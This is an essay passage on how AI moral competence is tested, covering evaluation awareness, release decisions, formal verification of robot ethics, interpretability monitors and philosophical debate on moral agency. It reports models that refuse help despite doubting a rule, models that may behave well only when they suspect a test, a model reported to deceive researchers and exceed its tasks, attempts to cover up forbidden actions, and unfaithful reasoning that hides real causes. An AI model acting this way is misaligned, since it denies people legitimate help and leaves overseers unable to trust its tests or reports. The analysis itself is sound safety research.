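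In some refusals, the model recognised that a rule was questionable and still declined to help, which is the plainest form of the gap between knowing and doing. The models are claimed to have done this often, but nobody knows how often. In 56.5 per cent of the refusals involving bad rules, the model had considered whether the rule deserved compliance, but it could have concluded that the rule was fine. The figure is also probably too high, because the automatic judge identified such reasoning more often than human reviewers did.

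### When the subject recognises the test

The strongest practical objection to tests of conduct is that models may be able to tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching. It may also behave worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters, which may explain what happened to the animals in HarvestBench.

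In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models several questions about each, such as whether it came from a real task or an assessment. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether models are improving, but within each of the three commercial families that Li and colleagues tested, newer models did better than older ones.

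Other researchers count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test unprompted. The scale in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test". Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic describes the rate for the later Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it.

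A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, which assumes the models answered honestly. But a model could game a test without being very accurate at spotting one. It could behave well whenever it had any suspicion, and would lose little if it was wrong. Such a model would also behave well in much of its real work, wherever that work resembled a test, so the danger would lie in the real situations that least resembled one.

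Contamination, meaning prior exposure to the test cases, is a separate problem, because a model can repeat a learnt response without detecting that it is being tested. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues guarded against this by removing their 25 games from the training data for one of their agent's components. Such removal is hardly possible for a model trained on much of the internet. The training data of a current model may well include accounts of Lynch and colleagues' experiment, including which behaviour shocked people.

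Testers respond by writing new cases after a model's training has ended. They measure how easily models recognise a test and report that beside the result, as Li and colleagues recommend. They also build tests from real conversations, for instance by deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own, so that nobody has to invent the user. Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, and have shown that suppressing those signs can change how it behaves. None of these methods guarantees that a model will mistake a test for real use.

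### Decisions that depend on these tests

Developers now use such tests to decide what to release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

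Evaluation awareness does not seriously undermine a decision to hold back a model that deceives its testers. If a model deceives them even when it could easily guess that it is being tested, there is little reason to expect more honesty elsewhere. The model might have misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake, but holding back a safe model loses a company some money and time, while releasing a deceptive one may do a great deal of harm.

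A good result is much harder to interpret. OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that month, and *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that in OpenAI's tests the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that, because the model so often recognised tests, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a blog post, criticises a test in which OpenAI planted a second, illegitimate "flag" (the proof that a problem has been solved) in the software around some very hard problems. The post argues that a model could pass many of the published tests without being aligned.

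Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on how it had tested the model, OpenAI added the caveat that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training, which matters to readers worried that the model might have seen the tests during training.

Anthropic's system cards cover a wide range of conduct. The card for Sonnet 5 compares the model with its predecessor on resistance to misuse, unprompted risky behaviour, flattery, and "wet blanket" replies that are needlessly discouraging or moralising. Scores can improve while the developer becomes less sure of what they show. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had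 behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Conduct in ordinary use

Since staged cases are hard to trust, testers could instead watch what models do in real work, where there is no staging to detect. Real use also provides far more cases, including situations that no tester would think of. For everyday conduct, this approach seems right. A clinic that wants to know whether its medicine robot is patient with people who refuse their pills would learn more from a year of logs than from invented refusals.

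But logs contain few of the situations that matter most. Suppose the robot has handled 3,000 refusals without a serious lapse. If the cases are alike and independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand. But if only 20 of the 3,000 were emergencies with no human within reach, the same level of confidence allows a failure rate of almost 14 per cent in such emergencies. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 emergencies without a serious lapse, and if the robot handled them badly, patients would be harmed before the clinic found out.

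*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, similarly criticises tests that imitate everyday use. It argues that figures from mundane tasks cannot support sweeping claims about a model's alignment. An agent could handle a million customer enquiries courteously without ever having an opportunity to blackmail anyone.

So testers still have to stage the rare and serious cases, which tend to look the most artificial. Lazar's lab would like to extend the work on blind refusal to very clearly unjust orders from very clearly illegitimate regimes, but one obstacle is that models may recognise such cases as tests.

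## Verification and inspection of the mechanism

A model that recognises a staged emergency can behave better than it would in a real one. This would not mislead a tester who could read the model's decision rules and check them for every emergency at once.

Arnold and Scheutz reject imitation as a standard and propose judging autonomous systems by verification, which they want designers to make possible from the start. Designers would write norms into the system explicitly, and the system would reach its decisions from those norms by steps that a person can trace and that reliably determine what it does. The Andersons' medicine robot comes fairly close to this. A doctor who wonders why it e-mailed her at four can look up the level of each duty at that hour and the principle the robot applied. The kitchen timer holds only a time of day, so she would learn nothing about the patient by inspecting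 it.

### Checking every case

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a design always meets a stated requirement. Testing only samples what the system does. Suppose a robot's decision to call the doctor depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is competent, whether she is in danger and whether the doctor already knows. A tester could watch five hundred refusals without seeing a patient who is in danger and not competent, and whose doctor doesn't know. There are only eight combinations, so a computer can run the robot's program on all of them and report any in which the robot fails to call when it should.

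Real programs have too many combinations to list by hand, so engineers use model checking, in which software builds a model of everything the program could do and searches it for a violation of a requirement written in logic. If the search finishes without finding one, no violation is possible, at least in the model.

### Asimov's laws on a real robot

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) verified the part of a working robot's software that makes its ethical decisions. The experiment used two Nao robots, the same model as the medicine robot. One played a human who might walk towards a dangerous object, A, or a safe one, B. The other had to decide where to go, and about once a second it simulated its options and measured the outcome of each.

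For norms, they borrowed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from fiction. They chose the laws because they are simple and well known, and did not endorse them. To compare two options, the robot goes through three questions in order:

1. Does one option keep the human further from danger?
2. If they tie, does one bring the robot closer to where a human has ordered it to go?
3. If they still tie, does one keep the robot itself further from danger?

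Two options tie if both are good enough, which in most of the trials meant staying at least 1.5 metres from A.

In one trial the human heads for A, the robot's own goal is B, and nobody has given the robot an order. It has five options: going to A, going to B, or intercepting the human at one of three points along the path. Only the first two interception points would keep the human from getting too close to A. Both put the robot in danger, but the first is less dangerous, so the robot goes there. The human stops, and the robot carries on to B.

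The requirement for the first law looks like this:

□(B(current(*t₁*)) → ¬P(*t₂* ≺ *t₁*))

Here □ means "always", B means "the robot believes", P means "the robot's calculations show", and *t₂* ≺ *t₁* means that option 2 is better than option 1 for the human's safety. So whenever the robot settles on option 1, its calculations do not show option 2 to be safer for the human. (The formula printed in the paper has the two options the other way round. If ≺ means "is better than", as the paper's text says, that version would rule out choosing the safer option. The explanation beside it is correct, so this is probably a slip in writing up, but a model checker will check whichever formula it receives.)

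The other two requirements follow the same pattern. If the robot chooses an option that takes it further from its ordered destination, the alternative must be worse for the human. If it chooses an option that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative must be worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

Bremner and colleagues then had the model checker feed the decision software every possible combination of comparisons. With two options, the checker confirmed each law in under a minute. With three, there were so many combinations that they gave up after a week. They also tried to prove that the robot would always choose an option, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. If option 1 is safer than option 2, option 2 is safer than option 3, and option 3 is safer than option 1, none is best and the robot picks nothing.

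Distances cannot form a cycle like this, so Bremner and colleagues added the assumption that the comparisons never do. The checker could then confirm everything for three options. It took about three days for each requirement and searched 1.7 million states for each law.

The proof covers three options, still fewer than the five in the rescue trial. Bremner and colleagues say that three are enough because the software adds three interception points, but this seems to overlook the other two options, A and B. The result probably extends to five, since the robot compares options in pairs, but this would need a separate argument. The proof is also about a model that software translated from the robot's code, so it applies to the robot only if the translation is correct.

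### What the proof leaves out

The robot locates everything using four cameras, and its simulation assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards one of the objects and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. A child who dodged round the robot would break these assumptions and might get hurt, even though the proof would still be valid. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that such a robot always does the right thing, but they claim that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". Acting for the right reasons is close to what moral competence means, and within its narrow range the proof gives stronger evidence than a behavioural test could.

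An agent can act for the right reasons at every step and still often fail to prevent harm. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled a robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot never picks an action it predicts will end with a human in the hole unless every other action would end that way too. Yet in this model, the second human fell into the hole 72 per cent of the time. The robot always moved first to a far corner, close to its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. The hole then lay between it and the second human. The robot looked only one action ahead, so it could not predict that a harmless move might leave it with only bad options.

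The model also matched reality poorly. In the model, the first human never fell. Dennis and colleagues were reproducing physical experiments in which small robots also played the humans, and in those experiments the robot saved at least one of the two humans in only about 58 per cent of runs.

A proof also depends on norms that it does not test. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the correct system. Their example is a smart home on fire in the dark, which can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, or do both. Its norms came from the principle of double effect, a doctrine rooted in Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its requirements is that no bad consequence be the means to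 a good one.

The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. Evacuating people with the lights on therefore scores 9. But people need the lights on to see their way out, which made a bad consequence the means to a good one. The system applied the doctrine exactly as written and ruled out the successful evacuation.

The designers had not expected this, and at first they could not agree on what to do about it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on, rather than as a means to anything. This changes the verdict even though the fire is the same. They conclude that engineers should check the norms against scenarios with a known right answer, because it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve a list of norms.

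In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) ranked four norms for an uncrewed aircraft, with not harming people at the top and not damaging property at the bottom. They then checked that in an emergency the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available. This is a sensible way to catch bad norms, but the tester has to think of the scenario and know the right answer, though she can stick to easy cases.

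### Norms that nobody wrote down

A large language model has no ranked list of norms to check. A developer can write down principles and train a model to follow them, but training changes billions of numbers, and no single number represents a rule such as the one against deceiving patients. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^470 different prompts of a hundred items each.

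Even with unlimited computing power, verifiers would have to define the requirement they are checking. For the Nao robot, "danger" meant being within a certain distance of a marked object. Nobody has a comparable definition of putting unfair pressure on a patient. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already described full formal verification as probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components do not work by explicit rules.

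Some researchers hope to keep part of the method. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' values but stores them as explicit rules, which it checks against standard scenarios whenever they change. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout a system's development. Another option is to let a language model make suggestions and have a small, verified program veto the bad ones.

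In *Black Box Deployed*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy is sceptical of such combinations. He argues that a rigid supervisor probably could not contain a far more capable model, which might learn to look compliant. This seems right for norms about what a model says, but too pessimistic about some physical actions. A program that locks the medicine drawer once the patient has had the prescribed dose does not need to understand the model's arguments, and engineers could verify it with ordinary methods. But the program would not stop the model from bullying the patient into taking that dose.

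### Ten functional criteria

Brophy concludes that the older criteria for artificial moral agents, such as full transparency, no longer fit. He calls it a category error to demand full transparency from a language model. He proposes ten criteria that concern what a system does, and sketches how testers might measure each of them:

| Criterion | What the system should do | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
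| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of defensible human judgements | People mark its responses to dilemmas, for instance in moral Turing tests |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the social, cultural and practical situation | The same marking |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist bias | Audits of training data, stress tests, consistency of outputs |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own limits | Responses to ambiguous questions |
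| Systemic resilience | Keep its standards under attack or strain | Deliberate attacks |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | Results on other criteria, surveys, how far people rely on it |
| Corrigibility | Change when people correct it | Speed and effectiveness of the change |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | Clarity, consistency and usefulness of its written reasoning |
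| Functional autonomy | Handle morally important tasks without constant supervision | Tasks it completes alone |
| Moral imagination | Respond creatively to new problems and criticise bad norms | Open-ended tasks in new scenarios |

Almost everything in the last column is behaviour. The main exception is the audit of training data, which examines what went into the model rather than how it decides. So the criteria return us to behavioural testing, as Brophy more or less intends. They are still an improvement on a single moral Turing test, because testers must attack the system, correct it and see what happens next.

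Items on the list can also conflict. Brophy uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. A model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck. If widely accepted norms set the standard, condemning him would have counted towards moral concordance at the time, while moral imagination calls for defending him. The list includes no rule for deciding which should take priority.

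The argument for giving up on transparency is also incomplete. Brophy says that insisting on real understanding would rule out most advanced AI, which people already use. But a standard is not too high just because language models cannot meet it. For some decisions, such as who gets an organ transplant, a hospital could reasonably keep the standard and not use a language model.

### What a model writes about its reasons

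Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A tester can use this reasoning in place of readable rules to trace a decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer. Brophy cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues as evidence that it may not be faithful.

A tester can look for unfaithful reasoning by changing a detail that should not affect the decision. Suppose a model decides a hundred times whether to call a patient's doctor, and calls 40 times. In another hundred trials, the tester adds that the patient's son is a journalist, and the model calls 80 times. If the model's reasoning always cites the patient's health and never her son, about half of the 80 explanations leave out something that made the difference.

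Brophy accepts that explanations may be invented, but thinks they can still be useful. He calls an explanation a "sound confabulation" if it justifies the decision well without describing what caused it. A doctor who knows the patient can use such an explanation to judge whether the decision was justified. But Brophy also hopes that written reasoning will help developers find "moral bugs", and a sound confabulation would hinder this by leaving out the real cause. For example, a system might assign a doctor to a patient because her child is a journalist, but give an excellent explanation that doesn't mention this. If the next patient, whose son drives a bus, got neither a doctor nor a good explanation, nothing in the first explanation would have led a developer to expect it.

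Written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the model then has to use what it writes. Newer models need written reasoning less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that people reading it are less able to catch problems. Moral questions may be especially affected, because deciding whether to respect a refusal takes far fewer steps than a long calculation. A model could easily reach its verdict before writing the justification.

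Reasoning that suggests a bad motive is still worth taking seriously. If a model writes that it will call the doctor because the son might cause trouble, the tester gains evidence about its motive that the call alone would not have provided. But developers who penalise such remarks in training may only teach the model to leave them out.

### Looking inside

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable. If they find a pattern that is active whenever a case describes a confused patient, however the case is worded, they could suppress it while the model processes the case of the delirious woman who refuses a hip operation. If the new answer accepts her refusal and no longer raises the question of who can decide for her, then her confusion partly caused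 the original answer.

Experiments like this could address the facsimile problem more directly than any written answer, because they don't rely on the model's account of itself. They can also mislead. The pattern taken to represent the woman's confusion might instead track old age, or the model might represent her confusion in several places, so that suppressing one changes nothing. Even a perfect experiment would show only which considerations affected the model's decision. The designers of the smart home could read all of its rules and still did not foresee what it would do in a fire.

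For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into components that people can interpret and describing how these work together. A complete description would have been the closest equivalent to reading the Nao robot's rules. Producing one has proved difficult, and Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team similarly turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

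Less ambitious tools are already useful. According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models. Investigators also use interpretability after something has gone wrong, such as when a model has attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action, to find out what it was "thinking". Anthropic used this kind of analysis to find out what Claude Mythos 5 knew during its reckless actions, and such evidence is relevant to moral competence.

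Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation of a model's internal activity can be fluent and wrong, just like the model's own explanation, so researchers have to check the translation against what the model does.

Even a fairly accurate monitor would leave a clinic with many false alarms to investigate. Suppose a robot makes a million decisions, a hundred of them for bad reasons, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. The monitor would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which only 90 would be correct, and would miss ten bad decisions. Staff could investigate the alarms, but to estimate how many bad decisions the monitor misses, they would need to test it on cases in which they already knew the robot's reasons were bad.

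## Can behaviour establish moral agency?

Interpretability researchers may one day show that a medicine robot e-mailed the doctor because the patient was in danger. That would not settle whether the robot is a moral agent, because a moral agent must also be answerable for what it does. Suppose the robot e-mails the doctor too late and the patient dies. It apologises to the patient's family, explains accurately what it should have done, and handles later refusals of medicine better. If a nurse did all this, nobody would doubt that she was a moral agent.

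A sceptic thinks that the same behaviour shows much less about the robot, and can argue as follows:

1. Moral agency requires some property, M.
2. Something without M could behave in exactly the same way as something with it.
3. So no test of behaviour can establish that a machine is a moral agent.

Sceptics argue that moral agency requires some property M, though they disagree about what M is. If they are right that it is required, and something could behave as if it had M without having it, then Allen, Varner and Zinser were wrong to let a machine qualify as a moral agent by passing the moral Turing test. *When is any agent a moral agent?* also rejects using the test as a litmus test for agency. The sceptics' argument is more convincing for some candidates for M than for others.

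### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. If it burns its hand, it shouts but feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, protect people from injustice, and sometimes insult and betray them, all without feeling sympathy or guilt. The argument depends on whether moral agency requires sentience, which the zombie lacks and which Véliz defines as, at a minimum, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

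Véliz's main argument is that moral agents respond to reasons *as* reasons. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. She says the same of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot treats the shopper's aching arms as an instruction, since it has no desires and no idea what aching is like. People imagine what their actions will do to others, and flinch or smile at the thought. They must have felt some pain themselves, but not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz thinks that for a machine that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

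She also discusses psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and report what other people think is right, but who feel no remorse. She agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. Psychopaths are sentient, so this does not directly show that sentience matters. Véliz claims that moral agency may require emotions such as guilt, and that these emotions require sentience. The example does make lookalikes seem less far-fetched, at least in written tests of moral judgement, where a psychopath might do very well.

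As part of her case, Véliz wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it. Users of language models now routinely change the models' answers by giving them reasons. Véliz could reply that the models process words about pain without grasping what pain is. That may be true, but sceptics can no longer cite unresponsiveness to argument as separate evidence that a program is not an agent.

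### Freedom and intention

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from a standard philosophical account of action, which has five conditions:

- The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
- The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect.
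- The effect is on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

Johnson grants that a computer that switches off a life-support machine meets the last four conditions. She thinks it fails the first because it has no mental states, and in particular no intention to act. She believes such an intention comes from an agent's freedom.

In Johnson's example, John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible. Both want to stop her and both see a gun, but only John shoots. Since their beliefs and desires are identical, Johnson attributes the difference to John's intention to act, which he formed freely. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks that morality makes no sense without it.

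John's intention shows in his behaviour, because he shoots and Jack doesn't, but we cannot observe whether he formed it freely. A robot that picked a random number and fired whenever it was even would also shoot on some occasions and not on others in identical circumstances, without choosing anything. So an agent could easily appear free without being free.

However, Johnson's conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents is too strong. She accepts that some computers may be non-deterministic, but says we cannot know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters for morality. If we cannot know, we should suspend judgement about whether they are free.

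Kenneth Himma (2009) writes in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent needs two capacities. It must be able to choose its acts freely, which a man can't do if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. It must also know right from wrong, which involves using moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying the principle to clear cases.

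A tester can look for most of this knowledge in an agent's behaviour, and many tests of language models already do this. But if, as Himma argues, both capacities presuppose consciousness, such tests cannot establish that an agent has them. He thinks it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame, however sophisticated its computing. His version of the argument therefore rests largely on the same claim as Véliz's.

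### The right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. They argue that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, so no robot can replicate it. They also argue that even if a weapon made the same decisions as a good soldier in every case, those decisions would be morally deficient because the weapon would not make them for the right reasons.

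Only the point about reasons helps the sceptic. If robots cannot replicate moral judgement, they will sooner or later behave differently from moral agents, so none will be a perfect lookalike. Véliz's argument has a similar difficulty. She imagines a programmer who tries to stop a robot from making people suffer by telling it not to make them cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children, and if the programmer added an exception for vaccines, it would go wrong somewhere else. If she is right that this will keep happening, a long enough test would show that the robot is not a moral agent.

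The claim that rules cannot capture moral judgement may not apply to every machine. Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that the problem lies in how people program machines, and that a machine without consciousness need not follow a moral rulebook. Large language models already do not work from one.

The point about reasons is harder to answer. Suppose two soldiers each hold their fire when an enemy raises his hands. One does so because the man has surrendered, and the other because he wants to save ammunition. They behave identically, but only the first respects the surrender. According to Purves and colleagues, an autonomous weapon could never hold its fire for the first soldier's reason.

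### Nobody to punish

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, who also devised the triage test for moral status, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it could not control which targets it chose. Sparrow thinks we cannot hold the weapon responsible either, because we cannot punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

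Here M is the capacity to be punished, and it is easy to imagine a robot that behaves as if it had this capacity but lacks it. The robot could plead for mercy and look miserable in a cell without minding being there. Véliz says that locking it up would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

It is less clear that responsibility requires the capacity to be punished. A war criminal who dies before his trial escapes punishment, but he was still responsible for his crimes. Sparrow could answer that the man was at least the kind of being that can suffer. But that answer makes responsibility depend on the capacity to suffer, and Sparrow would need a reason for thinking that it does.

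Blame also involves more than making people suffer. We ask wrongdoers to explain themselves, put things right and behave better, and a machine might be able to do all three. Semler similarly argues that a machine that cannot be happy might still deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reason, even if praising it would be pointless when the only aim is to make the recipient happy.

### Agency without a mind

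In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defend a "mind-less morality", in which moral agency requires none of the mental properties on the sceptics' lists. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, explains their three conditions for being an agent. The system must change its state in response to a stimulus, be able to change its state without one, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. If such a system can do good or evil, it can be a moral agent. A medicine robot that answers patients, starts its rounds unprompted and learns from experience when to call the doctor would qualify, and Floridi and Sanders think dogs can qualify too.

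A tester could find good evidence for each of these conditions by watching what the system does. But Floridi and Sanders make moral agency this easy to establish by separating accountability from responsibility. On their view, an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions. They hold that a moral agent can lack these states.

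Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. That is the usual meaning of the phrase, and the one that matters to the dead patient's family, who already know that the robot sent the e-mail late and want to know whether it deserves their anger.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, suggests judging a concept by whether it draws attention to something important without hiding something else. Floridi and Sanders's concept does draw attention to harm that a system can cause without anyone intending it. But it puts the robot in the same category as the nurse, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between them that the family cares about.

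Semler keeps a demanding standard for moral agency and denies only that consciousness is part of it. She imagines a team that gives a robot every capacity a moral agent needs, as far as possible without making it conscious, and asks what the robot would lack. It would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Similarly, we cannot imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but we still understand that it is wrong to make one suffer.

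Véliz would reply that we have at least felt some pain and can extend our understanding from there. Semler doubts that this is how we understand suffering very different from our own. A woman does not understand depression just because she has been sad, and someone with depression might reasonably object if she claimed to. Semler accepts that her case is partly speculative, since nothing today has moral understanding without consciousness.

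Semler's examples show that we can understand a harm without having experienced it. The claim that something could understand harm without ever having experienced anything is much stronger. Sceptics therefore cannot simply assume that moral agency requires consciousness, but Semler has not shown that it doesn't.

#### Changing the question

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argue that the debate over artificial moral agency is confused and has little practical use. They propose dropping it and asking instead how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume every participant is a moral agent. For instance, a hospital might ask whether a robot may sit on its ethics committee, or whether a robot's apology can close a complaint.

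Véliz finds this unsatisfying because the practical questions are why we care about agency. If a machine is not a moral agent, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does. If it is one, she thinks we should presumably be able to sue it and should recognise its rights.

Behdadi and Munthe seem to be right that the hospital need not wait for a theory of M. It can refuse to close a complaint after the robot's apology on the grounds that the family wants to hear from the people in charge. But another natural reason for refusing is that the robot is not really sorry. That reason raises the question of agency again, but only as one consideration among several, and the hospital can often act without answering it.

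### What the agent would have done otherwise

Other critics of the sceptical argument accept that agency requires M but deny that lookalikes are possible. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On their view, to believe that a patient is in danger is to be in a state that is caused by signs of danger and that, combined with a wish to protect her, leads to a call to the doctor. If M is a state of this kind, anything in a state with all the same causes and effects must have M.

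Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, takes this view of beliefs, desires and intentions, and compares machines with groups such as companies. Many philosophers think a company can intend to open a factory because of how it makes decisions, even though it has no brain. Gudmunsen thinks many artificial systems already have intentional states by this standard.

This reply does not rule out a machine that behaves like a moral agent without being one, because two things can behave alike and work very differently inside. For example, an imaginary machine that stores a reply to every conversation has nothing inside it that functions as a belief.

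Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines an alien called TJ who arrives on Earth, speaks English and interacts with people. Semler asks whether it should affect our view of TJ's moral agency to learn that TJ's brain is made of gummy worms, or that it is a crowd of shrunken humans in a tiny control room. For a functionalist, the gummy worms need not count against TJ's moral agency as long as they are organised in the right way. The shrunken humans are more of a problem, because they might be making TJ's decisions, and TJ's behaviour might not reveal this.

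Behaviour is more likely to establish moral agency when M is acting for the right reasons. On Semler's account, an agent that responds to moral reasons would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. For example, someone dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other. The same idea distinguishes the two soldiers. The one who is saving ammunition would shoot the man with his hands up if he had plenty to spare, while the other would still hold his fire.

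If whether an agent acts *because* of a reason depends entirely on what it would do in other circumstances, then the two soldiers, who behave alike on the day of the surrender, would behave differently in some other situation. Tests of moral competence that vary the facts of a case rely on such differences.

A tester can try only some of these situations, so even on this account a pass is not conclusive. The account also works for only some candidates for M. Véliz's zombie would do whatever a person would do in *every* situation, but she would still say that it does not feel the pull of any reason. Anyone who wants to rule out zombies also needs to be a functionalist about consciousness, a much more controversial position.

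Behaviour would be even weaker evidence if moral agency depended on an agent's history. Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, and thinks that artificial systems that evolve would be better candidates. If the reason is where their values came from, two robots could be physically identical and only the one that evolved would be a moral agent. We make similar judgements about people, so this is less odd than it sounds. If we learned that someone had secretly implanted a woman's values last night, we would hesitate to blame her for acting on them this morning, even if she behaved normally.

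### Judging other people

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm defended the moral Turing test by arguing that we have no access to other people's inner states either. Coeckelbergh points out that people would think someone mad if he often wondered whether his wife was a robot or his colleague a zombie. Even a court deciding whether a defendant was responsible for a killing cannot inspect his free will and must rely on how he appears. It reconstructs the events and tries to imagine the situation from his point of view, which it can do well or badly.

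This is awkward for the sceptic, because if the possibility of lookalikes means that behaviour cannot establish a robot's moral agency, it also means that behaviour cannot establish the nurse's. Yet we are as sure that she is a moral agent as we are of most things.

Coeckelbergh concludes that we should stop looking for hidden mental states and ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to whatever appears to have them. He compares this to the theatre, where we judge an actor by whether he appears to have his character's feelings. Virtual responsibility would bring only virtual blame and punishment. In 2009 he did not think any robot yet appeared to be a moral agent, so he said we should blame users and designers when something went wrong.

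Appearance is a risky standard for machines because a manufacturer can design it. If a company gives its robot a contrite voice and programs it to apologise well, customers may become less angry with the company, although it has done nothing to make the robot safer. Courts also look beyond appearances, contrary to what Coeckelbergh suggests. They may hear evidence about a defendant's brain or medication, which can change how responsible he seems even if every witness agrees about what he did.

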